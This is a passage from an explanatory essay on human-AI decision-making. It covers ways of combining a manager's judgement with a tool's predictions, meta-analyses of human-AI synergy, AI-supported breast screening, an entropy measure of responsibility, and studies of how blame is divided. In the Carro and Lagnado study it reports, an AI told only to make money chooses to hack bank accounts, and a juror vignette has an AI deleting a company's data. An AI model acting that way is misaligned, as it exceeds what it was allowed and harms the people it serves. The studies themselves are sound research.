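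That doesn't help if she and the model rely on the same evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when a model already uses everything in the information it shares with the human, merging in the human's opinion by this rule makes the probabilities worse. They tested this on 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people, merging the human answers with versions of an image classifier that differed in how well calibrated they were. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictions. A second test used images of skin lesions and simulated humans. Better calibration did improve the merged predictions when the classifier saw only the image and the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and where the lesion was on the body. By the same logic, a manager adds little by studying rosters the tool has already processed, but a good deal if she knows that one of the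 nurses has started an evening course.

The rule also loses part of what the manager knows. Calibration is always relative to some way of grouping cases. She might group teams by whether two members have an old quarrel, and have an accurate sense of how often each group runs into trouble. But the rule receives only one word from her, so "conflict" becomes 0.86 whether or not the team has an old quarrel. Nalisnick and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that the merged prediction is no longer calibrated for the human's groups. This holds for both the Bayesian rule and the alternative of training a second model on the two predictions. Both methods can preserve the first model's calibration, though the Bayesian rule does so only if the independence assumption holds. In their simulation of the second-model method, stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies within the human's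 groups by an average of 9 percentage points when human and model had overlapping information, and 14 when they did not. They suggest asking the human for several judgements of the same case, or training the model to be calibrated for the human's groups as well.

### Sending each case to one of them

Under delegation, the question is who is likelier to be right about the case at hand. If every mistake costs the same, the best rule is to send a case to the human when

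P(human is right | case) > the probability of the model's most likely answer.

For teams at 0.70, the model predicts "conflict" and is right in 70 of 100 cases. The manager is right in 77, correctly saying "conflict" in 56 and "no conflict" in 21, so the decision goes to her.

With these error rates, she is more likely to be right than the model when its probability lies between about 0.27 and 0.78. Outside that range the model is more likely to be right, so it should decide. The Bayesian rule would pick the same answers here, because her opinion can move the merged probability across one half only within that range. But the Bayesian rule requires her opinion on every team, while with delegation she doesn't have to judge the clear cases.

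The example also shows where complementarity comes from. Suppose the model gives half of all teams 0.70 and the other half 0.95. Alone, the model is right in 82.5 per cent of cases and the manager in about 78 per cent. If she decides the uncertain half and the model decides the rest, they are right in 86 per cent. She is less accurate overall, but the pair does better than the model alone because the model's scores identify the half on which she is more accurate.

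The system often lacks the information to identify which cases she will judge better than the model. Suppose she has talked to the nurses in half of the teams at 0.70, and is right about 95 per cent of those teams but only 59 per cent of the others. Her average is still 77 per cent, so a system that has only the records sends her all the teams. A system that also had information about the conversations would send her the first half and leave the rest to the model, and accuracy would be 82.5 per cent.

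Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, the part of the system that assigns cases must sort them finely enough to separate those where the human is better from those where the model is. This becomes harder the finer the human's expertise, and a system that did it completely might contain so much information about her judgement that she was no longer needed. If she relies on information the system cannot observe, some loss is unavoidable unless that information never changes which of the two is more accurate. They conclude that in such cases it is better to combine the human's and model's judgements than to delegate each case to one of them. Their proofs optimistically assume that both human and model are calibrated, so the difficulties are likely to be worse in practice.

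The manager could instead decide for herself about the teams she knows first-hand. That works if she can tell when her knowledge is good, which people can't always do.

### Why better confidence scores don't reliably help

With an advisory tool, the person deciding has to combine the tool's advice with her own judgment. In two sets of experiments cited by Nalisnick and colleagues, accurate confidence figures did not lead to better decisions than inaccurate ones, contrary to what one would expect. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed away from the accurate figure. Cao and colleagues found that showing confidence scores helped equally whether or not the scores were calibrated.

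The table of 100 teams suggests a reason. The figure of 0.70 is correct across all 100, but the true rate is 86 per cent among the 65 teams that worry the manager and 40 per cent among the 35 that don't. The displayed number is therefore wrong for both groups. To correct it, she would need to know her own error rates and apply Bayes' rule during a busy morning. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, who analysed this problem mathematically, propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the human's confidence. The hospital could do that only if it collected her opinion first.

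Merging predictions from two sources can make them worse, even when both sources are well calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in 2025 that any fixed rule for merging calibrated predictions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate source, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same source. A team can rely on merging to help only if it knows something about how the sources' errors are related.

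### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Humans with AI scored 0.64 higher than humans alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

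That average combines two opposite results. When the human alone was better than the AI, the two together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, they fell short of it by 0.54. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which gave people advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, shows the same pattern. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the advice. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the advice, still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. More than 95 per cent of the systems they studied left the final decision to a human, as Cabrera's experiment did. Only three experiments assigned human and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

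Two years later Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the study for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. The October run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Pairs did better where human and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extracted figures may be wrong.

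More capable AI has therefore not closed the gap, and may well have widened it, since a better model leaves fewer tasks on which the human does better. Access to a strong model can also help people very little. In a medical trial that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors scored 74 per cent on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

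One reason for more optimism is that most of the experiments behind the 2024 results gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. In studies that explained the AI's advice but withheld the outcomes, the pair did worse than its better member by 0.31. In studies that gave both explanations and outcomes, the pair did better by 0.30, though the margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it makes sense that feedback would help, because people can't learn whether to trust the AI or themselves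 without seeing which was right.

The other reason is that complementarity does occur with generative AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and the model raised their scores by 24 percentage points on average. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. The paper attributes this to skill at drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors. A person can use that skill in a conversation, where she can ask follow-up questions, but she has much less chance to use it when the AI only puts a flag on a roster.

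### Advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people decide better with advice from more AIs, in experiments with 348 participants. People predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases.

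Three AIs were better than one on two of the three tasks, but five brought no further benefit. For example, accuracy on income rose from about 71 to 74 per cent with three. If advisers made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. But these AIs were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. Three products trained on the same hospital's rosters would have the same problem.

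Agreement among the AIs also persuaded people when the AIs were wrong. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, but 60 per cent of the time when one AI dissented from the wrong majority. A three-to-two split among five AIs produced no significant gain on any task, and the authors think it confused people. A manager who receives three matching flags should first check whether they come from the same records. If so, the three flags deserve little more weight than one.

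### Breast screening

The best-known success comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

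Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers found after a clear screening result were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless tumours.

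The AI-supported procedure beat two specialists, so the AI augmented a strong baseline. This does not prove complementarity, because no group had the AI reading alone, and an AI alone can find more cancers than a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in British screening data, an AI from Google working alone found 54 per cent of cancers, counting those that surfaced up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 44 per cent. The AI raised slightly more false alarms.

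The Swedish arrangement mixes assistance and delegation. The AI determined how much human attention each case received and then advised the people reading it, but it never decided a case. A low score removed the second reading, but a person still had to do the first before a woman could be cleared.

Other ways of adding AI to the same job have done less well. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second human reader with AI in historical data on 50,000 British women, and had pairs of specialists settle the disputed cases. Of the cancers that originally surfaced between screening rounds, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32.4 per cent, but only 8.8 per cent remained flagged after the specialists' review. With two human readers, the share fell from 15.4 per cent to 5.9 per cent. The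 specialists had some reason to overrule flags, since doing so also removed most of the false alarms, and in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. Overall, the procedure was as accurate as two human readers and needed far fewer readings, but it lost most of the early warnings because the specialists could not tell the correct ones from the false ones.

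The order of reading matters too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists saw a first reading by either an AI or a colleague before giving their own. Final decisions were right in 80.8 per cent of cases after an AI reading and 85.0 per cent after a human one. The radiologists were more likely to overturn the AI's mistakes than a colleague's, but the AI made more mistakes.

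In an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure did better than conventional reading. The procedure comes close to the Bayesian ideal of independent opinions merged by a rule fixed beforehand. A British study with a similar design, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, shows how much extra work it took to find more cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 cases for another reading, the readers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer. About nine in ten of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one.

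### What separates the successes from the failures

A human and an AI can decide better together when they make different mistakes and someone can tell, case by case, whose answer to prefer, even if the human is not the better predictor overall. People could tell in the bird task but not in the hotel-review task. The doctors with GPT-4 had excellent advice but no good way to recognise that it was better than their own judgement.

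The successful screening designs made this easier by settling the roles in advance. Researchers knew how the software performed before they fixed its threshold, and radiologists did not have to work out how far to trust it before each decision about a second reading. Biopsies and later screening rounds also showed which readings had been right. False alarms were easy to dismiss, often with a glance at an older image.

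*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for choosing such roles, which divides a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention. In memory, AI retrieves past decisions and keeps track of who knows what, while people supply experience that nobody wrote down and check that the records are accurate and current. On the ward, the tool might show that someone swapped out of the last three shifts with a given team, and the manager would find out why. In reasoning, AI looks for inconsistencies and overlooked options, while people weigh competing values and answer for the result.

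This is a sensible starting point, but like Fitts's list, it describes what people and machines are generally good at. A hospital needs to know how a particular manager and tool perform with its own nurses. General lists also go out of date quickly when models improve every few months. Gonzalez and colleagues partly address these problems by including continuous evaluation in their design principles.

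For the ward, that means measuring the manager alone, the tool alone and the two together. The hospital could hide the tool's flags for some months while the manager records her own predictions, then compare the flags and her predictions with what happened. But if she separates two nurses, nobody will learn whether they would have clashed, so the hospital will have the least evidence about the pairs that worried her most. It could leave some of those pairs together to find out, but that would be an experiment on its own staff.

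## How much of an advised decision is the human's own, and who gets the blame?

Two managers can be equally accurate with the same tool even if one copies its output and the other overrules it often, wrongly as often as rightly. The hospital therefore can't work out how far the decisions are the manager's just from how often the manager and the tool are right, alone and together. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed distinguishing such cases by measuring causal responsibility, which is how far the human's own input, beyond the machine's, determines what is done. Causal responsibility is a share in the outcome, not a duty, and people assigning blame after a failure often pay little attention to it.

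### Measuring influence with entropy

Suppose the ward tool also flags individual nurses who may need help, and flags 20 per cent of them each month. The manager then decides, nurse by nurse, whether to step in. Douer and Meyer's measure depends on how well an outsider could guess the manager's decisions from the flags alone.

The unit comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1 ÷ *p*) bits of surprise. Heads from a fair coin carries one bit, and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries three. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

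H(*X*) = sum over all outcomes of *p* × log₂(1 ÷ *p*).

If the manager steps in for 20 per cent of nurses, each decision to step in carries 2.32 bits and each decision to leave a nurse alone carries 0.32. The entropy of her decision is therefore 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. A yes-or-no decision can have at most one bit of entropy, as a fair coin toss does. If she never stepped in, the entropy would be zero, because her decisions would be completely predictable.

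Now let *X* be her decision and *Y* the tool's output. The conditional entropy H(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains about her decision once the outsider has seen the flags. Causal responsibility is the fraction that remains:

responsibility = H(*X* | *Y*) ÷ H(*X*).

It is 0 when the flags settle her decision completely, and 1 when they give no help in guessing it.

A manager who follows the tool 99 per cent of the time, whether or not it flags a nurse, steps in for 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.6 per cent of nurses. Her decisions therefore have an entropy of 0.734 bits. Once we know whether the tool flagged a nurse, there is only a 1 per cent chance that she goes against it, so the remaining entropy is 0.081 bits. Her score is 0.081 ÷ 0.734, or about 0.11. The table adds three other managers.

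| Manager | Steps in if flagged | Steps in if not flagged | Entropy of her decision | Entropy left after seeing the flags | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool 99% of the time | 99% | 1% | 0.734 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Follows the tool 95% of the time | 95% | 5% | 0.778 | 0.286 | 0.37 |
| Picks and chooses | 60% | 10% | 0.722 | 0.569 | 0.79 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

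Entropy gives a lot of weight to rare departures from the tool's advice that nobody could predict from the flags, so the score is not the share of decisions that the manager makes herself, though it is easy to misread that way. The manager who scores 0.37 goes against the tool for only 5 nurses in 100. The one who scores 0.79 does so for 16, leaving alone 8 whom the tool flagged and approaching 8 whom it did not.

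### Influence without quality

The main objection to the measure is that a manager who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, even though she ignores the tool and finds out nothing about her nurses. This happens because the measure covers only how much she influenced the decision, not whether she used that influence well.

The measure also gives odd results at the bottom of the scale. A manager who always did the opposite of what the tool suggested would score 0, because its flags would still predict her decisions perfectly. A manager who never looked at the tool but knew her nurses so well that her decisions always matched its suggestions would also score 0. The second case is more troubling, because a good manager with a good tool should often agree with it. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, a human who is as able as the machine scores between 0.6 and 0.8 when both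 are poor at the task, but only 0.4 to 0.6 when both are good.

Another approach bases responsibility on whether the outcome would have changed if the person had acted differently. In the "counterfactual pivotality" model, which Douer and Meyer discuss, a person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's action decisive. With an advisory tool, the manager's action is already decisive because nothing happens without her, so *N* is 0. Her responsibility is therefore 1 even if she approves every proposal unread, in which case the entropy measure gives 0.

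A grievance panel needs the pivotality model to judge whether she could have prevented the harm, while a hospital needs the entropy measure to judge whether her approval adds anything to the tool. Douer and Meyer set the pivotality model aside because it assesses one known past event, whereas a designer needs an average over many future ones.

Computing that average requires knowing how the manager and the tool behave, and their behaviour has to stay the same. Both conditions are hard to meet on a ward with 30 nurses. A manager who departs from the tool's advice in 1 case in 100 does so about once every three months, so it could take many months of records to tell a score of 0.11 from one of 0.37. By then the manager will have learned more about the tool, and the supplier may have updated it. Douer and Meyer suggest recomputing the score at intervals to see whether it settles. Their model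 also leaves out the time a decision takes.

Later work answers part of the objection about quality. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add measures for a single past event. One assesses what the human contributed to the information behind the decision, and another how reasonable the action was. The coin-tosser would presumably score badly on both. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a causal model of the whole decision process and bases each party's blameworthiness on what that party knew about the possible outcomes.

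Despite its flaws, the entropy measure is useful for showing that a "human in the loop" can have little influence. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon that classifies targets but leaves the decision to fire to an operator. They assumed a rational operator who knew how good the machine was. When the machine could tell targets from other objects more than twice as well as the operator, the operator's score fell below 0.2. When it was more than three times as good, the score was close to 0. The score was the same whether the operator had to approve each shot or could only abort it, because the operator had the same information in both cases. An operator in that position has the duty to decide but almost no influence on the decision, even if the policy calls for human control.

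### What people contribute, and what they feel they contribute

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the formula with people's behaviour, because people are not perfectly rational. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a simulated factory. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, which tended to be longer for defective items. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for the same item. The experimenters made the task easy for half the students and hard for the other half by changing how much the lengths of defective and non-defective items overlapped.

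Each student worked with an accurate system, which classified 87 per cent of items correctly, and a weaker one, which classified 69 per cent correctly. They judged 100 items with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice. They lost two points for letting a defective item through and one for rejecting a sound one.

The table compares three figures. The theoretical score is what an ideally rational student would get, and the measured score comes from the students' actual choices. Felt responsibility is the students' average answer, on a 1-to-7 scale, to three questions about their own contribution.

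| Student and system | Theoretical score | Measured score | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak student, accurate system | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Accurate student, weak system | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Accurate student, accurate system | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

The formula did reasonably well except when weak students had an accurate system. Those students kept overruling a system that was much more accurate than they were, and had nearly four times as much influence on the decisions as they should have had. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the lights.

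A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was so cautious that it showed a red light for about 80 per cent of items, only about half of which were defective. The formula predicted that students would rely much less on the cautious system, and they did. Their measured score was 0.85 with the cautious system and 0.43 with the ordinary one, compared with theoretical scores of 0.73 and 0.12. A hospital that lowers the threshold for a flag could likewise push decisions back onto the manager without meaning to.

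Across the six group averages, measured scores correlated with the theoretical ones at 0.98 and with felt responsibility at 0.94. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because six averages reveal little about individuals and a correlation can be almost perfect even when one prediction is off by 0.34, as happened here.

The study measured felt responsibility by asking students how far they had relied on the system and whether they could have managed without it, which is closer to a sense of influence than to guilt or duty. Their answers depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If the same is true on a ward, a manager who thinks highly of the tool may feel less responsible than her contribution warrants.

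### A tank of spoiled milk

A case from a dairy in Israel shows how far colleagues' judgements can depart from the calculation. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an alert that tells an operator when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, so he can start flushing it with detergent. Faulty sensors cause about one false alert a month across all the tanks, and 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct. Flushing a tank that still holds milk wastes 5,040 shekels on average, while walking over to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750.

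Suppose an alert arrives but the operator thinks the tank still has milk in it. Operators estimated that they are right about this nine times in ten. But false alerts are so rare that the chance of milk in the tank is only about 0.2 per cent, and the expected loss from flushing is about 11 shekels. The operator should therefore flush every time, which makes his causal responsibility zero.

The researchers then told five people at the dairy about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the person who obeyed the alert had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible for the loss, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.

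Douer and colleagues compare this harshness to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. It is unclear whether the laboratory experiments support this comparison. Students rated another person's responsibility higher than their own, but the questions differed, and after rescaling the answers were nearly the same.

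Five opinions from one factory are weak evidence, but the harsher ones were partly justified. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The operator could have called him, but the calculation included only flushing the tank or taking a 15-minute walk, both of which would have cost much more than a short call. So the score of zero depends on the options the researchers put in the model as well as on the alert's reliability.

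### Blaming the human, blaming the machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the employee's partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but didn't reveal which member had made the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

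The human received between 7 and 14 more points when the partner was an AI rather than another person. (For the largest gap, the paper's summary gives 14.17 points, but the averages in its text imply 13.17.) The increase was about as large for a filing error that only caused overtime as for falsified financial information. It also appeared when participants imagined being the employee. In the study with the smallest gap, they gave themselves 47.8 points, slightly less than half, with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. When they judged somebody else, that person got about 64 or 65 points with an AI partner and 51 to 55 with a human one.

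Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning that participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose than a human partner would. In the one study that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Neither threats to participants' self-worth nor the degree to which they thought their partner had a mind of its own explained the shift.

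These scenarios cannot show what happens when people have something to lose, because no participant faced dismissal or an angry customer. Nor had any of them worked with the AI before judging it. The slider ran only between the human and the AI, so participants who thought the bank should answer for its own software could not record that, and may have moved the slider towards the human because blaming a program seemed pointless. The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In most of the comparisons for which the paper gives the spread, answers varied at least 50% more when the partner was an AI, so some people were probably blaming the machine heavily while others excused it altogether. Finally, the bank's AI was a partner in a joint decision. With an advisory tool, everyone knows that the manager decided, which might well increase her share of the blame.

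A machine's rank may also affect how much people blame it, but the evidence is thin. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 people guide aircraft to safety in a simple game, with advice from six artificial teammates that all made errors at the same rate. The teammates looked either human or mechanical and wore one, two or three stars, while the participant held two. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the human-like teammate with three stars 0.62 points more than the human-like one with one star. However, when asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, they gave much the same answer for every rank, so the stars may not have conveyed rank. The scale also measured only how much participants blamed the teammate, so it does not support the paper's further claim that they accepted more blame themselves.

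Other experiments have found people blaming the machine more than the human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user had given it instructions. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI 74 and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the AI 47 and the user 87.

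Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. Of their stories, this one is closest to an advisory tool. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, the person got about 87 and the AI 57. When the AI suggested only making money and the person thought of the hacking, the person got 94 and the AI about 25. A manager who acts on a bad flag can therefore expect more blame than the tool, though the tool would get some too. The comparison is loose, because hacking a bank is plainly wrong whoever suggests it, whereas separating two nurses on a plausible flag may be reasonable.

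Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they compare different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner. Carro and Lagnado compared the human with the AI and found that their relative blame depended on who had chosen the harmful step. Some studies disagree even on similar questions. In studies of driving, Awad and colleagues found less blame for the automated member of a team when both drivers had erred, while Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested.

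When somebody must pay for a harm, any blame placed on a machine has to be shifted to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Whether they did so had little to do with how humanlike they found the AI systems in their own lives.

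The experimenters then told the jurors that an AI cannot be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again. In one case, three jurors had each originally given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another spread them roughly in proportion to the other parties' original shares, ending with 12 per cent for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, so the deployer's share fell.

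Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, 71 ended with more fault on the victim, the user or both. Much of this happened because the remaining shares had to add up to 100. But in 26 judgements the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share. On the ward, the victim would be the nurse and the user the manager.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers were asking who should bear such blame long before these experiments. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. He argued that a person can be responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. If the machine cannot bear responsibility either, nobody can be held responsible for that behaviour.

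One reply is that people rarely need to foresee a particular mistake to be responsible for it. A hospital director who buys a tool that learns from rosters knows that it will misjudge some nurses, even if she can't tell which ones. She still chose to use it, and the tracing condition for meaningful human control leads back to choices of that kind. Another reply is that organisations can decide in advance who must answer for errors, even those nobody could have predicted, much as the law makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. This settles who must answer and who must pay, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves moral blame, which was Matthias's concern.

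Blame may also be hard to assign because too many people could be responsible, a problem Kiener calls "responsibility abundance" (cited by Nyilasy and colleagues). That seems a better description of the ward. The manager approved the decision, the director chose the tool, the supplier set its threshold and somebody in the personnel office kept the records it used. An advisory tool leaves less of a gap in responsibility than a machine that acts by itself, because a person always makes the decision. But the gap returns if the manager has no information apart from the tool's and never has a good reason to overrule it.

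Madeleine Clare Elish identified a nearly opposite danger, which she called the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Both dangers can arise in the same case, since an operator can be blamed when nobody deserves blame.

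The dairy workers' ratings fit Elish's idea of the crumple zone well, and so do the decisions of the jurors who moved the AI's share of the fault to the user. Carro and Lagnado's results show that the idea has limits, since the user got less blame than an AI that had chosen its own methods. The crumple zone is therefore a greater risk with advisory tools, where the human always takes the last step.

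The operator is sometimes at fault too. A manager may have little influence because the hospital put her in a double bind, or because she stopped reading the flags. The entropy measure alone can't distinguish these cases, and a careless manager could use it as an excuse, since approving everything unread brings her score down to 0. It would help to compare her measured score with the theoretical one, which is what a careful manager would score with the same records and the same ten minutes. Suppose she scores 0.1. If the theoretical score is also 0.1, the hospital has given her a job in which she can contribute almost nothing. If it is 0.6, she could have contributed much more but neglected the job.

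Arguments about the operator and the machine tend to overlook the people who brought them together. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call these people integrators in *Integrators at War*, which is about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war. Integrators fit a system into an existing organisation and translate between its developers and its users. Müller and colleagues observe that most people don't notice integrators as long as they do their job well. When something goes wrong, people blame "design faults" or "user error", and neither label covers the integrators' work.

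Their historical example is the Japanese navy's use of codes in 1942. The mathematics behind most codes is robust, but the navy kept reusing the same codewords for places, which let American codebreakers work out that it was about to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues argue that better integration, and especially better training, would have led to safer habits. On the ward, an integrator might have connected the tool to the sick-leave records, scheduled the flags to arrive ten minutes before the shift change and given managers an hour's training. Each of these choices could cause a bad decision even if the software worked as designed and the manager did her best.

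How people judge those involved in a harm also depends on who else they are told about. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants rated the developer as a major cause of the harm. Ratings of the user fell, mainly in the version where the AI had chosen the hacking, and ratings of the AI hardly changed. A grievance panel that hears only about the manager and the tool is likely to blame the manager too much. It should also question whoever set the threshold for the flags and whoever decided when they would reach the manager.

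## Do human overseers catch bad advice about people?

A grievance panel that blames the manager for acting on a bad flag assumes she could have recognised it as bad. Employers make the same assumption when they rely on human review to make AI advice safe. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review.

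Overseers can fail in three ways. The manager may not notice that a flag is wrong, perhaps because she has never seen the two nurses work together. She may doubt the flag but defer to it, because ignoring a warning is harder to justify afterwards than following it. Or she may reject a correct flag because it concerns a nurse she likes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) lists similar points among the wrong assumptions behind human oversight: that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions".

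Failing to notice and deferring are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. The manager makes an error of omission if she overlooks a quarrel because the tool raised no flag. She makes an error of commission if she separates two nurses because of a flag, although she has seen them work well together. Rejecting good advice out of prejudice is the opposite problem, so making managers more sceptical of every flag may reduce automation bias but leave more room for favouritism.

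### Choosing applicants with a fair or a biased AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a large experiment on hiring and lending run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how many to pay back.

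The researchers used the results to train AIs to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made twelve choices between two applicants. A third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI, and a third saw grades from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

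Nobody therefore had to discover the bias, yet the professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them equally fair in a questionnaire afterwards. They did not follow either AI very closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

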